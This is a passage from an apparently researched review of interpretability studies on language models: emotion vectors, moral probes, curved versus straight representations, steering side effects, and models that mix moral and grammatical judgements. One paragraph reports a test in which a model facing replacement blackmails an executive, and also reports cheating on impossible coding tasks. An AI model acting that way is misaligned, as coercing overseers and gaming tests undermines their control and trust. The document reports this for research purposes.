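If the network stores a concept as a manifold, researchers can sometimes reassemble it from features that each cover part of it. Bhalla and colleagues grouped features by whether they tended to be active together or to exclude each other, after adjusting for how often each was active overall. This worked better than comparing the features' vectors, since features that cover neighbouring stretches of a curve need not point the same way. The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as an unexpected one for measurement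 error and imprecision in scientific texts. They describe it as an unreliable workaround, because features that respond to several things at once make it harder to tell which features belong together.

The best-established cases of curved concepts are things like days and colours. Days form a circle, and colours form a bowl-like surface with hue running around it. Bhalla and colleagues' plots also show smooth structures for age and temperature, but they list both shapes simply as lines. These descriptions are compatible, because a line can bend through space and still keep its values in a single order, but the list doesn't include how far these lines bend. Their closest case to a value concept is political bias, which they list only as one-dimensional and continuous.

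### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Emotions are a better guide to values, since many of them involve a judgement of good or bad and people often feel them in degrees. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "desperate". They averaged the model's hidden states over each emotion's stories, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed directions that also varied in emotionally neutral text.

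The direction of greatest variation among the resulting vectors ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. It accounted for 26 per cent of the variation and had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. The second direction (15 per cent) roughly tracked arousal, the intensity of an emotion, with a correlation of 0.66. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) found a similar layout in a Gemma model that had not been trained as an assistant. It also found that more than half of the 171 emotions fell on the unpleasant side. It attributed this to the researchers' choice of words, because human ratings of the words predicted an even larger share there.

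The vectors affected Claude's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between two activities at a time, and added an emotion vector while it read half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the model's preference for those activities, and the "hostile" vector lowered it. Across 35 emotions, the size of the effect had a correlation of 0.85 with how well each emotion's activity had predicted preferences before steering.

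In one test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed him in 22 per cent of runs. The rate rose to 72 per cent when the researchers added the "desperate" vector at 5 per cent of the typical size of a hidden state, and fell to zero when they subtracted it or added "calm". In coding tasks that no honest solution could pass, moving "desperate" from −10 to +10 per cent raised the rate of cheating from about 5 to 70 per cent.

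Pushing along straight directions produced these large, mostly orderly effects, which counts against the idea that such directions are always a poor fit for value-laden concepts. The exception was the "angry" vector, which increased blackmail up to a strength of 2.5 per cent, after which the rate declined. The transcripts suggest that at high strength the model became so enraged that it exposed the affair to the whole company, which left it nothing to blackmail with. Anger kept rising, but the blackmail rate measured only one of its consequences. This is a simpler explanation for the reversal than a hidden state leaving a curve.

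The study can't show whether the concepts are curved, because every vector is a difference of averages, which always gives a straight direction. It does show that one direction per emotion would be too few. The model had two sets of emotion vectors, one for whoever is speaking and one for the other party to the conversation. The sets had nearly the same internal layout but were almost perpendicular, so a probe trained only on angry speakers would largely miss the model's representation of the other party's anger, even if both representations were perfectly straight.

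### Do emotions lie on a curve?

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, tested for a curve directly. They asked Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to name the emotion in Reddit comments and collected the hidden states from correct answers. They trained a linear classifier for each pair of emotions and treated its accuracy as the distance between the two. On the map built from these distances, emotions formed a V, with neutral at the point, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant emotions along the other.

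Choi and Weber compared two ways of mapping the emotions. One preserves straight-line distances, and the other measures distance by hopping between near neighbours, which lets it unroll a curve. They scored each map on trustworthiness, which measures how well it keeps each emotion's true neighbours close to it. With one dimension, the curved method scored 0.155 higher for Gemma and 0.099 higher for Mistral. With two dimensions, the advantage disappeared, and the curved method scored 0.001 lower for Gemma and 0.024 lower for Mistral. A half circle would explain this, because a single line has to fold or squeeze the half circle's two arms, while a plane holds the whole shape. Choi and Weber describe the overall geometry as almost Euclidean, meaning that straight-line methods remain adequate.

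Some of the bend could come from using accuracy as a distance, because accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent. If three emotions lay on a straight line, a classifier might separate neighbours 90 per cent of the time and the two ends 99 per cent of the time. A map drawn from those numbers would show a nearly equilateral triangle. Choi and Weber report that their main findings also hold with cosine distance between average hidden states, which has no such ceiling at these distances, so the ceiling probably doesn't account for the whole V.

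Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, used the same Reddit collection but found a different shape. They computed difference-of-means vectors for 27 emotions in three other open-weight models and projected them onto two axes, pleasantness and arousal, where they report that the vectors form a circle. Their circularity score is the average distance from the fitted centre divided by the standard deviation of those distances. It was 4.08 for Llama 3.1 8B, 3.13 for Qwen3-8B and 2.76 for Qwen3-14B. Points spread evenly over a filled disc would score 2.83, so Llama's emotions look like a ring, but the evidence for a ring in the Qwen models is weak.

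Even if the emotion vectors did form a ring, that would not show that a single emotion follows a curve as it gets stronger. The ring is an arrangement of 27 separate concepts, whereas the half circle traces one concept at different strengths. Mild irritation and fury could lie on one straight line even if anger, joy and calm lie on a circle.

Choi and Weber's study also contains evidence that some blur near a straight boundary is in the network. When a model named the wrong emotion, its hidden state tended to lie between that emotion and the labelled one, closer to the classifier's boundary than when it was right. Distances from the boundary predicted whether an answer was correct with 77.6 per cent accuracy for Gemma and 85.7 per cent for Mistral, compared with 69.4 and 82.2 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. If the classifier alone had produced the blur, these distances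 would not predict the models' mistakes. However, the models matched the labels on only 19 and 14 per cent of comments. Many of the "mistakes" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous comments, in which case part of the blur comes from the emotions people express.

### Moral concepts

No one appears to have published a similar test of curvature for harm, honesty or other moral concepts. The closest work measures how many directions these concepts involve. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained separate linear probes for six moral categories, such as care and loyalty, on open-weight OLMo models. Each probe learned from 32 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral. The six directions had an average cosine of 0.26 with one another, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts, so they overlap somewhat but are far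 from being a single direction.

Going by those figures, a single probe for morality would miss much of each value's direction. If every pair of directions had a cosine of exactly 0.26, their shared direction would have a cosine of 0.62 with each. A probe along it would capture about 38 per cent of the squared length of the care direction, and the same share of the loyalty direction. It could give the same score to a cruel sentence and a disloyal one, even if the model separates them clearly.

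Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas that set two categories against each other, such as care against authority when a nurse breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. Most of each dilemma's direction lay outside the plane of its two categories, so a simple sum of the two doesn't describe these states well. The remainder could represent conflict, as Reblitz-Richardson suggests, or reflect other ways in which dilemmas differ from simple moral sentences. In either case it would be another straight direction, not a sign of curvature. Similarly, researchers first described refusal as a single direction, and Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, later found several distinct directions for different kinds of refusal.

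A direct test of curvature needs moral examples in graded steps, such as the 251,334 crowd-sourced judgements that Li and colleagues used. Researchers could average the hidden states at each grade of harm, add up the distances between successive averages, and divide by the straight-line distance from the first average to the last. This ratio is 1 for a straight concept and 1.55 for the half circle.

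Without a correction for noise, this test would make even straight concepts look curved. With 4,096 dimensions, a scatter of 0.2 in each and 400 texts per grade, every average lies about 0.64 from its true position, which is more than the distance between neighbours on the half circle. A straight concept two units long with seven evenly spaced grades would then score about 2.6. To correct for this, researchers can split the texts into two halves, measure each difference between averages once in each half, and use the dot product of the two measurements as the squared distance. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it cancels on average.

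Another option is to vary one number in a fixed sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues did this with a message from a user whose pain had gone after a dose of Tylenol. The "terrified" vector was more active in late layers when the dose was 8,000 mg than when it was 1,000 mg. For harm, the number could be the amount a fraudster takes from a pensioner. Numbers can themselves have curved representations, as years do in Llama, so the same amounts would also need testing in a harmless sentence, such as one about the price of a car. A curve that appears only in the fraud sentences would be evidence that the model's concept of harm is curved.

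## Do the side effects of steering come from the network or from the intervention?

Steering a model towards one behaviour usually changes others as well. For example, steering a chatbot towards shorter answers can also make it seem less expert. If the network is responsible, the model links the two behaviours internally, so steering one tends to change the other. If the intervention is responsible, steering creates the link, either because the steering vector contains more than the intended concept or because adding it produces a hidden state that ordinary text never would.

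### Sixty-seven behaviours, steered one at a time

Most steering studies check a few side effects that the researchers chose in advance. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) checked for side effects systematically. They steered three open-weight models towards each of 67 behaviours in turn, including empathy, strictness in refusing, the use of analogies and the disclosure of uncertainty. Each time, they measured the change in all 67, producing a table they call the cross-effect matrix.

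Their vectors are differences of means between prompts that express a behaviour and prompts that suppress it. They added each vector at one middle layer, at every token, and at five strengths. To keep garbled text out of the results, they used only strengths at which the output's perplexity (how improbable the unsteered model rates a text) rose by no more than 20 per cent. With 96 prompts and four answers to each prompt at each strength, this came to about 128,000 answers per model. Gemma-4-31B, a larger Google model, then rated every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

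Δᵢⱼ = wᵢ × (average slope of j's score against the steering strength)

where wᵢ is the width of the range of strengths used for i. Δ is therefore the change in score from one end of the range to the other. Only behaviours whose own score moved reliably in the intended direction counted as steerable, but all 67 remained in the table as possible side effects.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
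|---|---|---|---|
| Steerable behaviours | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Median size of a significant effect, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mutual pairs with opposite signs | 39 | 95 | 53 |
| Variance in effects explained by similarity of directions (best version) | 22% | 23% | 19% |
| Share of the strongest pattern in the matrix | 64% | 64% | 65% |
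| Share of the strongest pattern in unsteered answers | 10.0% | 9.9% | 8.6% |

The median effect is small, a fifth or a quarter of a point, but each steered behaviour has 22 to 33 significant side effects on average, and some are large. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised the score for initiative by 1.09 points, and steering towards minimal answers lowered the score for giving examples by 0.92. Among the vectors that Ong and colleagues single out, the one for harmful-intent detection had the fewest side effects, with 9, while the one for initiative had 36.

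Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, so not every disturbance of the hidden state produces the same effects. But random directions are a weak baseline because, as Lee and Heimersheim argued in the dispute over SAE errors, they mostly miss the directions in which hidden states vary. Pushing along the difference between two ordinary hidden states, as Lee and Heimersheim did, would have been a harder test and shown how much of the effect is specific to the behaviour vectors.

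The scores also depend on a language model's judgement. A second model from a different developer agreed closely with the first (rank correlation 0.93), but agreement with people is less certain. One of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and the two rankings matched well enough to pass the study's threshold on only four, including harmful-intent detection and empathy.

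### Why similar directions don't predict similar effects

A common safety check compares a new steering vector with a known one, such as the refusal direction, and treats low cosine similarity as a sign that the new vector won't affect refusals. This check failed in the cross-effect matrix, where similarity to the refusal direction had little or no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal. Across all behaviours, the best version of the similarity measure explained at most 23 per cent of the variation in side effects.

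Part of the reason is that side effects, unlike similarity, can differ depending on which of the two values is steered. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where both effects were significant, 18 to 26 per cent had opposite signs. Nearly all of these reversals held up when Ong and colleagues checked each half of the prompts separately.

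A perfectly linear network can produce reversals, where steering one concept raises the reading of a second but steering the second lowers the reading of the first. A reversal alone is therefore not evidence of tangled concepts or broken tools. In the interference formula, steering along v with strength α changes the reading of concept j by α(bⱼ·v), and the reading vector bⱼ need not match the vector that steers j. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular steering vectors, v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1), and reading vectors b₁ = (1, −0.3) and b₂ = (0.4, 1). Steering concept 1 by one unit raises the reading of concept 2 by 0.4, while steering concept 2 by one unit lowers the reading of concept 1 by 0.3. Because the steering vectors have a cosine similarity of zero, we would expect no side effect in either direction from the usual check.

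### Forecasting side effects from ordinary text

Ong and colleagues built a forecast on this distinction. For each behaviour they trained a probe rⱼ on answers from the unsteered model, using a layer four or five layers after the one where they steer. They also fitted a matrix W that predicts the hidden state at the later layer from the state at the earlier one. The predicted side effect is

(W vᵢ)·rⱼ

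so the matrix carries the steering vector forward through the network and the probe reads off how much of behaviour j has arrived. Fitting both parts took between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers per model and no steering at all.

The method got the sign right for 68 to 78 per cent of the tenth of side effects that it predicted to be largest, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common sign. This is evidence that the side effects come at least partly from the network, because the method uses only ordinary text and could not have succeeded unless some of the relations between behaviours existed before steering.

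The evidence is weaker than those percentages suggest. Plain cosine similarity got the sign right in 66 to 75 per cent of its own top tenth, and a matched comparison found no reliable difference between the two methods. The forecast's main advantages are that it covers behaviours with no working steering vector and ranks side effects better. But its rankings had a correlation of only 0.27 to 0.39 with the measured ones, when measurement noise would have limited even a perfect forecast to about 0.8 to 0.9. The size of a side effect also depended mostly on which behaviour was being measured, which explained 34 to 49 per cent of the variance. The choice of steered behaviour explained 5 to 15 per cent, so some behaviours shift whichever behaviour is steered.

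To find where the forecast goes wrong, Ong and colleagues steered the models, recorded the actual change in the later hidden state, and applied the same probes to it. The correlations were about the same as before (0.27 to 0.45), so the matrix W was not the main problem. They then fitted new reading vectors directly to the measured side effects, which reached correlations of 0.65 to 0.70 on behaviours left out of the fitting. The later hidden state therefore contained much of the information about the side effects, but along different directions from the ones that track the same behaviours in ordinary text.

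Steering may produce states unlike those the probes were trained on, in which case the problem would come from the intervention. The probes may also have learned cues that accompany a behaviour in ordinary text without causing it, as Tiwari and colleagues found for a truth probe. In that case, the steering could be working properly and the probes could be wrong.

### A pattern that ordinary answers barely show

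Most of the variation in the cross-effect matrix comes from a single trade-off between elaboration and terseness. Vectors for many different behaviours made the models show more initiative, give more examples, explain more and write less punchy answers, or did the reverse. How strongly a vector showed this pattern correlated at 0.93 or more with how much it lengthened the answers. Length doesn't fully explain the pattern, though, because it remained when Ong and colleagues removed the judge's usual response to length from every score.

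Ong and colleagues also looked for the pattern in unsteered answers. The strongest pattern there explained only 8.6 to 10 per cent of the variance in the judge's scores, and it bore little resemblance to the one that steering produced (correlations of 0.05 to 0.27). They use this to rule out an artefact of the judge, because a judge that could not tell initiative from thoroughness would produce one dominant pattern in its scores for unsteered answers too. The result also suggests, though they don't draw this inference, that the intervention creates much of the pattern. If the network tied so many behaviours to elaboration, unsteered answers should show those ties as well.

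The comparison between 64 and 10 per cent overstates the gap. The 64 per cent comes from effects averaged over many answers, while the 10 per cent comes from single answers, which contain more noise. The 10 per cent also gives every behaviour equal weight, whereas easily moved behaviours dominate the 64 per cent. With equal weights in both, the matrix behaves as if it had about five independent patterns and the unsteered scores about thirty. That difference is still large, and averaging out noise may not explain all of it. But a real coupling can rarely show up in ordinary answers if they vary less in the direction of elaboration than steered ones do.

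A contaminated vector could produce the same result without anything unusual in the network. Prompts that express a behaviour may generally invite fuller answers than prompts that suppress it. Each difference of means would then contain some of the same elaboration direction, so steering towards either empathy or initiative would lengthen the answer. Results from Gemma-3-12B give this some support. The similarity of directions explained 1 per cent of the side effects at first, and 23 per cent after Ong and colleagues removed the component that all the directions shared. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same step made the predictions worse. Ong and colleagues removed the shared component only when comparing vectors. Steering with the cleaned vectors and building the matrix again would show directly how much of the pattern came from that component.

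Elaboration also explains only some of the side effects. Between 43 and 50 per cent of the significant side effects lay mostly outside the dominant pattern, and at least 80 per cent kept their sign once it was removed. Elaboration accounted for less than half of the effect on core safety behaviours such as refusal on the two Gemma models, compared with 60 per cent on Qwen. The remaining effects matter more to an auditor interested in values, and neither contamination by elaboration nor the judge's response to length explains them.

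### States that ordinary text doesn't produce

A hidden state is off-manifold if ordinary inputs don't produce it. Later layers are trained only on states that come from text, so they can respond erratically to other states. A push can create an off-manifold state if it is too strong or if it cuts straight across a curve, such as the half circle of moral wrongs. Even when every concept is a straight line, a push can create one by raising one concept without raising the others that normally rise with it.

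Suppose that thoroughness and length each vary across ordinary answers with a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation ρ is 0.9. The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a combination is, given how the two vary together. For a change of t in thoroughness and l in length,

D² = (t² − 2ρtl + l²) / (1 − ρ²)

Raising thoroughness by 2 without changing length gives D = 4.6, while also raising length by 1.8 gives D = 2. The resulting state is therefore more unusual when steering has no side effect on length.

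Steering should be judged only by the side effects that don't appear in ordinary variation, since those are the ones to blame on the intervention. If thorough answers are normally longer, a vector that makes answers both more thorough and longer reproduces a relation the network already has. Ong and colleagues compared side effects with ordinary variation only for the strongest pattern. Their data would allow the comparison for every pair of behaviours, because they had the judge rate all the unsteered answers on all 67 behaviours.

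They did find one sign that their steered states weren't far off-manifold. If steering pushed the network into states unlike those it normally produces, scores might be expected to change suddenly as steering got stronger, but most rose or fell almost in proportion to its strength. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line typically raised R² by only 0.06 to 0.08. Staying within the range where text remains coherent probably helped, so the finding provides little evidence about stronger steering.

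### Which vectors steer reliably?

Besides causing side effects on other behaviours, a steering vector can fail on its own target. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model from 2023, on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Braun built each vector from 250 question pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. On average the vectors shifted the model towards the intended answers, but for about a third of the questions they shifted it the other way. This share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across behaviours.

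Two properties of the training data predicted which behaviours would steer reliably. One is how well the individual pairs agree. Write Δᵢ for the difference between the two hidden states of pair i, and s for their average, which is the steering vector. If all the differences have the same length L, then

‖s‖ = L × (the average cosine between Δᵢ and s)

With an average cosine of 0.3, the steering vector is only 0.3 times as long as a typical difference, because the rest cancels out. Behaviours with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

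The other predictor is how well the vector separates the two kinds of hidden state. Braun projected the states onto the line between the two class averages and computed

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(var₊ + var₋))

which is the distance between the averages in units of the typical spread. Behaviours with a high d′ steered well, and those whose two groups overlapped steered badly.

Rewording the training prompts didn't make steering reliable. Seven kinds of prompt, with and without instructions and worked examples, produced vectors for the same behaviour with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but no kind was consistently better than the others. Depending on the kind of prompt, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 29 to 43 per cent of questions, and mostly the same behaviours steered well or badly with every kind. Braun concludes that a straight direction poorly approximates how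 the network represents the unreliable behaviours.

This explanation fits the results, but Braun didn't compare curved and straight representations, and scattered differences can also come from concepts that the network represents as straight directions. A set of questions about seeking power might mix money, political office and resistance to being switched off. If the network has a separate straight direction for each, the differences will point in different directions and their average will represent none of the three well. Classifiers separated the two groups of states even for the badly behaved sets, but that shows little because Braun fitted and tested them on the same 1,000 states.

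Similar predictions are possible for SAE features. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tested 300 features in each of four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Duan added each feature's vector to the hidden state and measured whether this shifted the next-token predictions in the same direction in different texts, and how many features in a later layer's dictionary changed as a by-product. Simple statistics gathered before steering predicted both measures better than a feature's frequency or typical strength did, although on Gemma 2 2B the advantage was smaller and depended more on the size of the intervention.

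The best single predictor of how many later features moved differed between models. In GPT-2 small it was crowding, the average cosine between a feature's vector and its nearest neighbours in the dictionary (correlation 0.47). In Llama 3.1 8B it was the feature's direct effect on the model's output vocabulary (0.46). Choosing features that the statistics marked as clean also helped in different ways. In Llama it cut the by-products per unit of effect from 0.28 to 0.21 but didn't make the effects more consistent, while in Pythia-70M it made them more consistent without reliably cutting the by-products.

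In a test on Llama alone, Duan kept the model, layers and texts the same and swapped the dictionary for one four times as wide. Side effects were still predictable, but the benefit of picking clean features was less stable and appeared as consistency instead of fewer by-products. The network was the same, so at least this change came from the dictionary. However, the swap replaced both the features used for steering and those used to count by-products, so we can't tell from this test which replacement was responsible.

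### Steering along a curve

If straight pushes cause side effects by leaving a curve, following the curve should remove them. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. For each possible answer they averaged the hidden states at layer 28, then fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve through the model's output probabilities, using the Hellinger distance between two distributions p and q:

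d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

They then compared the two curves. If the distance between Monday and Thursday in the hidden states matches the distance between the corresponding outputs, the shape of the hidden states reflects the model's behaviour. Distances along the fitted curve matched the distances between outputs much better than straight-line distances did.

| Concept | Correlation with output distance, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Deviation from natural outputs, curved steering | Deviation, straight steering |
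|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The last two columns come from steering. For every pair of answers, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the hidden state with each of 50 points between the two answers' averages, once along a straight line and once along the curve. The deviation adds up how far the model's output probabilities strayed from those that ordinary questions produce. The average deviation was 2.8 times lower along the curve. Between Monday and Thursday, steering along the curve moved the probability through Tuesday and Wednesday in order, while straight steering tended to make it jump from one day to a distant one and sometimes made unrelated words more probable than any day.

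Part of this success follows from the design, because the curve passes through the average state for Wednesday, where the model would be expected to answer "Wednesday". A second experiment is less open to that objection. Wurgaft and colleagues started from a natural sequence of outputs and searched for the hidden states that would produce it, without using the fitted curve as a target. The path they found lay closer to the curve than a straight line did. For weekdays, months and letters, the match had an R² of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for the straight line. For ages, it was weaker, at 0.47 compared with 0.24.

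Their test on a grid of words comes closest to measuring side effects. They gave the model long sequences in which each word was a neighbour of the previous one on a hidden 5 × 5 grid, so that it learned the layout from the prompt. Steering along the fitted surface moved the model's predictions up or down the grid and left their horizontal position almost unchanged. Steering in a straight line made the predictions jump between the endpoints.

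Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) show such a side effect more plainly in an earlier study, *The Shape of Beliefs*. They gave Llama 3.2 1B lists of numbers drawn at random from a bell curve. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions for the next one had roughly the right centre and spread. When the spread stayed at 100 and the centre moved from 300 to 700, the hidden states traced a curve. Steering halfway along the straight line between the ends of this curve moved the predicted centre to 500, as intended, but also made the predictions much more spread out. Steering along the curve itself moved the centre while largely preserving the spread.

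An equal mixture of the two end distributions has a centre of 500 and a spread of √(100² + 200²) ≈ 224, so it would behave much like the straight push. For a value concept, the equivalent would be a push meant to make a model's judgements moderately strict that instead made some very lenient and others very harsh.

But an unsteered model also makes wide predictions when the evidence conflicts. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the source of the numbers from a centre of 300 to one of 700 partway through a list, the model's predictions immediately became much wider and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The straight push may have led to a state that is off the curve for a spread of 100 but close to one the model reaches when uncertain. Sarfati and colleagues didn't compare the two kinds of state directly.

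### Does curved steering work for values?

Both studies used concepts with a known order and answers that fit in one word or number. Wurgaft and colleagues say their approach remains untested on refusal, sycophancy and persuasion. A model's next word doesn't show how sycophantic the model is, so researchers would first need another way to place hidden states along a scale of sycophancy.

Methods that need fewer labels may help with that. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026), a small network learns to arrange hidden states so that the distances between them match the distances between the model's outputs. It needs a list of possible answers, such as the seven weekdays, but nobody has to label each prompt or decide in advance whether the concept forms a circle or a line. On the same four tasks, it steered the model to the right answer every time. Its path was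 more natural than those of the other methods for weekdays and months, the two tasks with the fewest possible answers, but less natural for letters and ages. Oozeer and colleagues claim only that a useful approximation of a smooth manifold can be learned, not that a true one exists.

The closest test on values is *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026), which covers power-seeking, wealth-seeking, self-awareness, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) and four tones such as rudeness in two small open-weight models. It maps hidden states into a small space built from products of their coordinates, moves them in a straight line there, and maps them back, which produces a curve in the original space. It then restores whatever part of the state the mapping lost.

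For the four value-laden behaviours, the score is the largest increase in the probability of choosing the answer that shows the behaviour.

| Model and method | Power-seeking | Wealth-seeking | Self-awareness | Corrigibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, straight | 16 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, curved | 47 | 28 | 24 | 17 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, straight | 2.9 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, curved | 14.9 | 6.7 | 25.4 | 93.4 |

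Curved steering had the larger effect in seven of the eight comparisons. On the four tones, its effect was larger in three comparisons, smaller in four and equal in one. In Llama, straight steering raised rudeness by 85.7 percentage points, while curved steering raised it by only 26.1.

These results don't show that the values are curved or that curved steering is cleaner. Straight steering moved Phi by less than 3 points on these four behaviours but by 61 to 90 points on the four tones, so straight vectors can work on that model. The gap could mean that a straight direction captures Phi's value-laden behaviours poorly, or it could come from the tests, which used two-choice questions for the behaviours and free answers for the tones. Raval and colleagues also estimated how far each concept's hidden states depart from flat geometry, and found that many distances were longer along the states'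 own shape than in a straight line. But their estimate lengthens distances wherever the networks used to compute it disagree, which tends to happen where data are scarce. It can therefore exceed the straight-line distance even for a straight concept.

Most importantly, the main comparison measures only the intended effect. A method that raises power-seeking by 47 points instead of 16 might also change refusal, honesty and tone by three times as much. A fair test would match the two methods on the intended effect and then compare their side effects, for example by building the cross-effect matrix once with straight vectors and once with curved ones. Any side effects that disappear under curved steering would come from steering in a straight line. If others remain, and the same behaviours also vary together in unsteered answers, those side effects probably come from the network.

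## Which kinds of value does the network itself confuse?

The clearest sign that a blur is in the network would be confusion in its ordinary answers, with no probe, dictionary or steering vector involved. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) found such confusion when they asked language models to rate the grammar of sentences. Several models gave lower ratings to sentences about bad deeds.

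### Grammar marks for good deeds

People use the word "good" for a kind deed, a well-formed sentence and an expensive watch, but they distinguish these kinds of value. To test whether models do too, Cho and colleagues described 17 actions, seven admirable, three neutral and seven wrong, ranging from donating a kidney to selling counterfeit cancer drugs. They wrote each description in four versions, the first without mistakes and the last with at least four. Moral quality and grammar vary independently across the resulting 68 sentences, so a rater who judges them separately should give moral and grammar ratings that are almost uncorrelated.

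Two groups of 67 English speakers rated the sentences from −10 to +10, one for morality and the other for grammar, and the average ratings had a correlation of 0.05. The models' own morality and grammar ratings were more strongly correlated, at 0.58 in GPT-3.5, 0.46 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.33 in Gemma 2 9B. Qwen gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult", which contains no grammatical mistake. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement money on clean water for villages, which contains a small mistake as printed.

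A second set of 68 sentences placed an irrelevant object in each scene, and the models had to rate the object's economic value. In one, the narrator notices a watch on the nurse's wrist while donating a kidney, and the watch ranges from a $25 Casio to a Patek Philippe. When Qwen2.5 7B saw the objects alone, its ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the logarithm of the retail price. Inside the sentences, this fell to 0.30, while the correlation with moral ratings was 0.73. The model could estimate the objects' prices, but in context its economic ratings mostly followed the moral value of the scene.

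A later version of the study covers about 30 models. The table gives correlations for nine of them.

| Model | Grammar ratings and people's moral ratings | Grammar ratings and people's grammar ratings | Economic ratings and moral ratings | Economic ratings and price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
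| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

The last three models show neither confusion, and two of them have open weights. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small closed model, keeps grammar separate, but morality affects its economic ratings. Morality also affects the economic ratings of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, though less (0.28). So only some networks confuse kinds of value, and a result from Qwen2.5 7B, which many interpretability studies use, may not carry over to a stronger model.

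Morality influenced the chat models' judgements of grammar and price, but not the other way round. Every chat model's moral ratings had a correlation of at least 0.91 with people's, and close to zero with grammar or price. The high correlation with people's ratings doesn't show that the models have a fine-grained concept of morality, because 14 of the 17 actions are plainly good or plainly bad. A model that only sorted the actions into good, neutral and bad would have scored nearly as well.

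No interpretability tool was used to get these ratings, so none can have caused the confusion. The confusion also fits the behavioural definition of imprecision, because whatever variable drives Qwen's grammar ratings fails to separate a badly written sentence from a well-written one about a bad deed, and human raters separate them easily.

The wording or the statistics of the sentences could still explain part of this confusion. A model might treat a sentence as ungrammatical because it is improbable, and crimes may be rarer than kindnesses in its training text. Cho and colleagues tested this with sentences matched for perplexity, and a correlation of 0.40 remained. The economic result is easier to doubt because the instructions asked models to rate "the sentence" in terms of the value of the purchasable good, which a weak model could easily misread. People also didn't rate the objects in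 context, so we don't know how much a crime scene would lower their estimates.

### The same overlap inside the models

Cho and colleagues then looked for the confusion in hidden states. They built a difference-of-means vector for each kind of value from 48 contrasting pairs and projected the test sentences onto it. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between the morality and grammar projections peaked at 0.75, at layer 21. The grammar projection depended on how moral the action was, but the morality projection didn't depend reliably on the grammar. The ratings had shown the same asymmetry.

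Some of this overlap probably comes from the vectors. One moral contrast pairs someone who smuggles water into a besieged city with someone who detonates a nuclear device in an ocean trench. Sentences like these differ in plausibility and violence as well as morality. The correlation between the economic and morality projections also changed sign with depth. In Qwen it was 0.37 in an early layer and −0.80 in a middle one, although the model's ratings of economic value and morality were positively related throughout.

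The overlap also appears in models that don't show the confusion. Mistral Small 24B has overlapping projections for morality and grammar, but its grammar marks barely follow morality (0.13). Either its later layers don't use the overlap or the vectors created it. Correlated projections alone are therefore weak evidence of confusion, so the argument has to rest on the ratings.

An intervention gives stronger evidence, because it ties the moral direction to the ratings. With d the moral vector at unit length, Cho and colleagues changed each hidden state x at one layer to

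x′ = x − α(d·x)d

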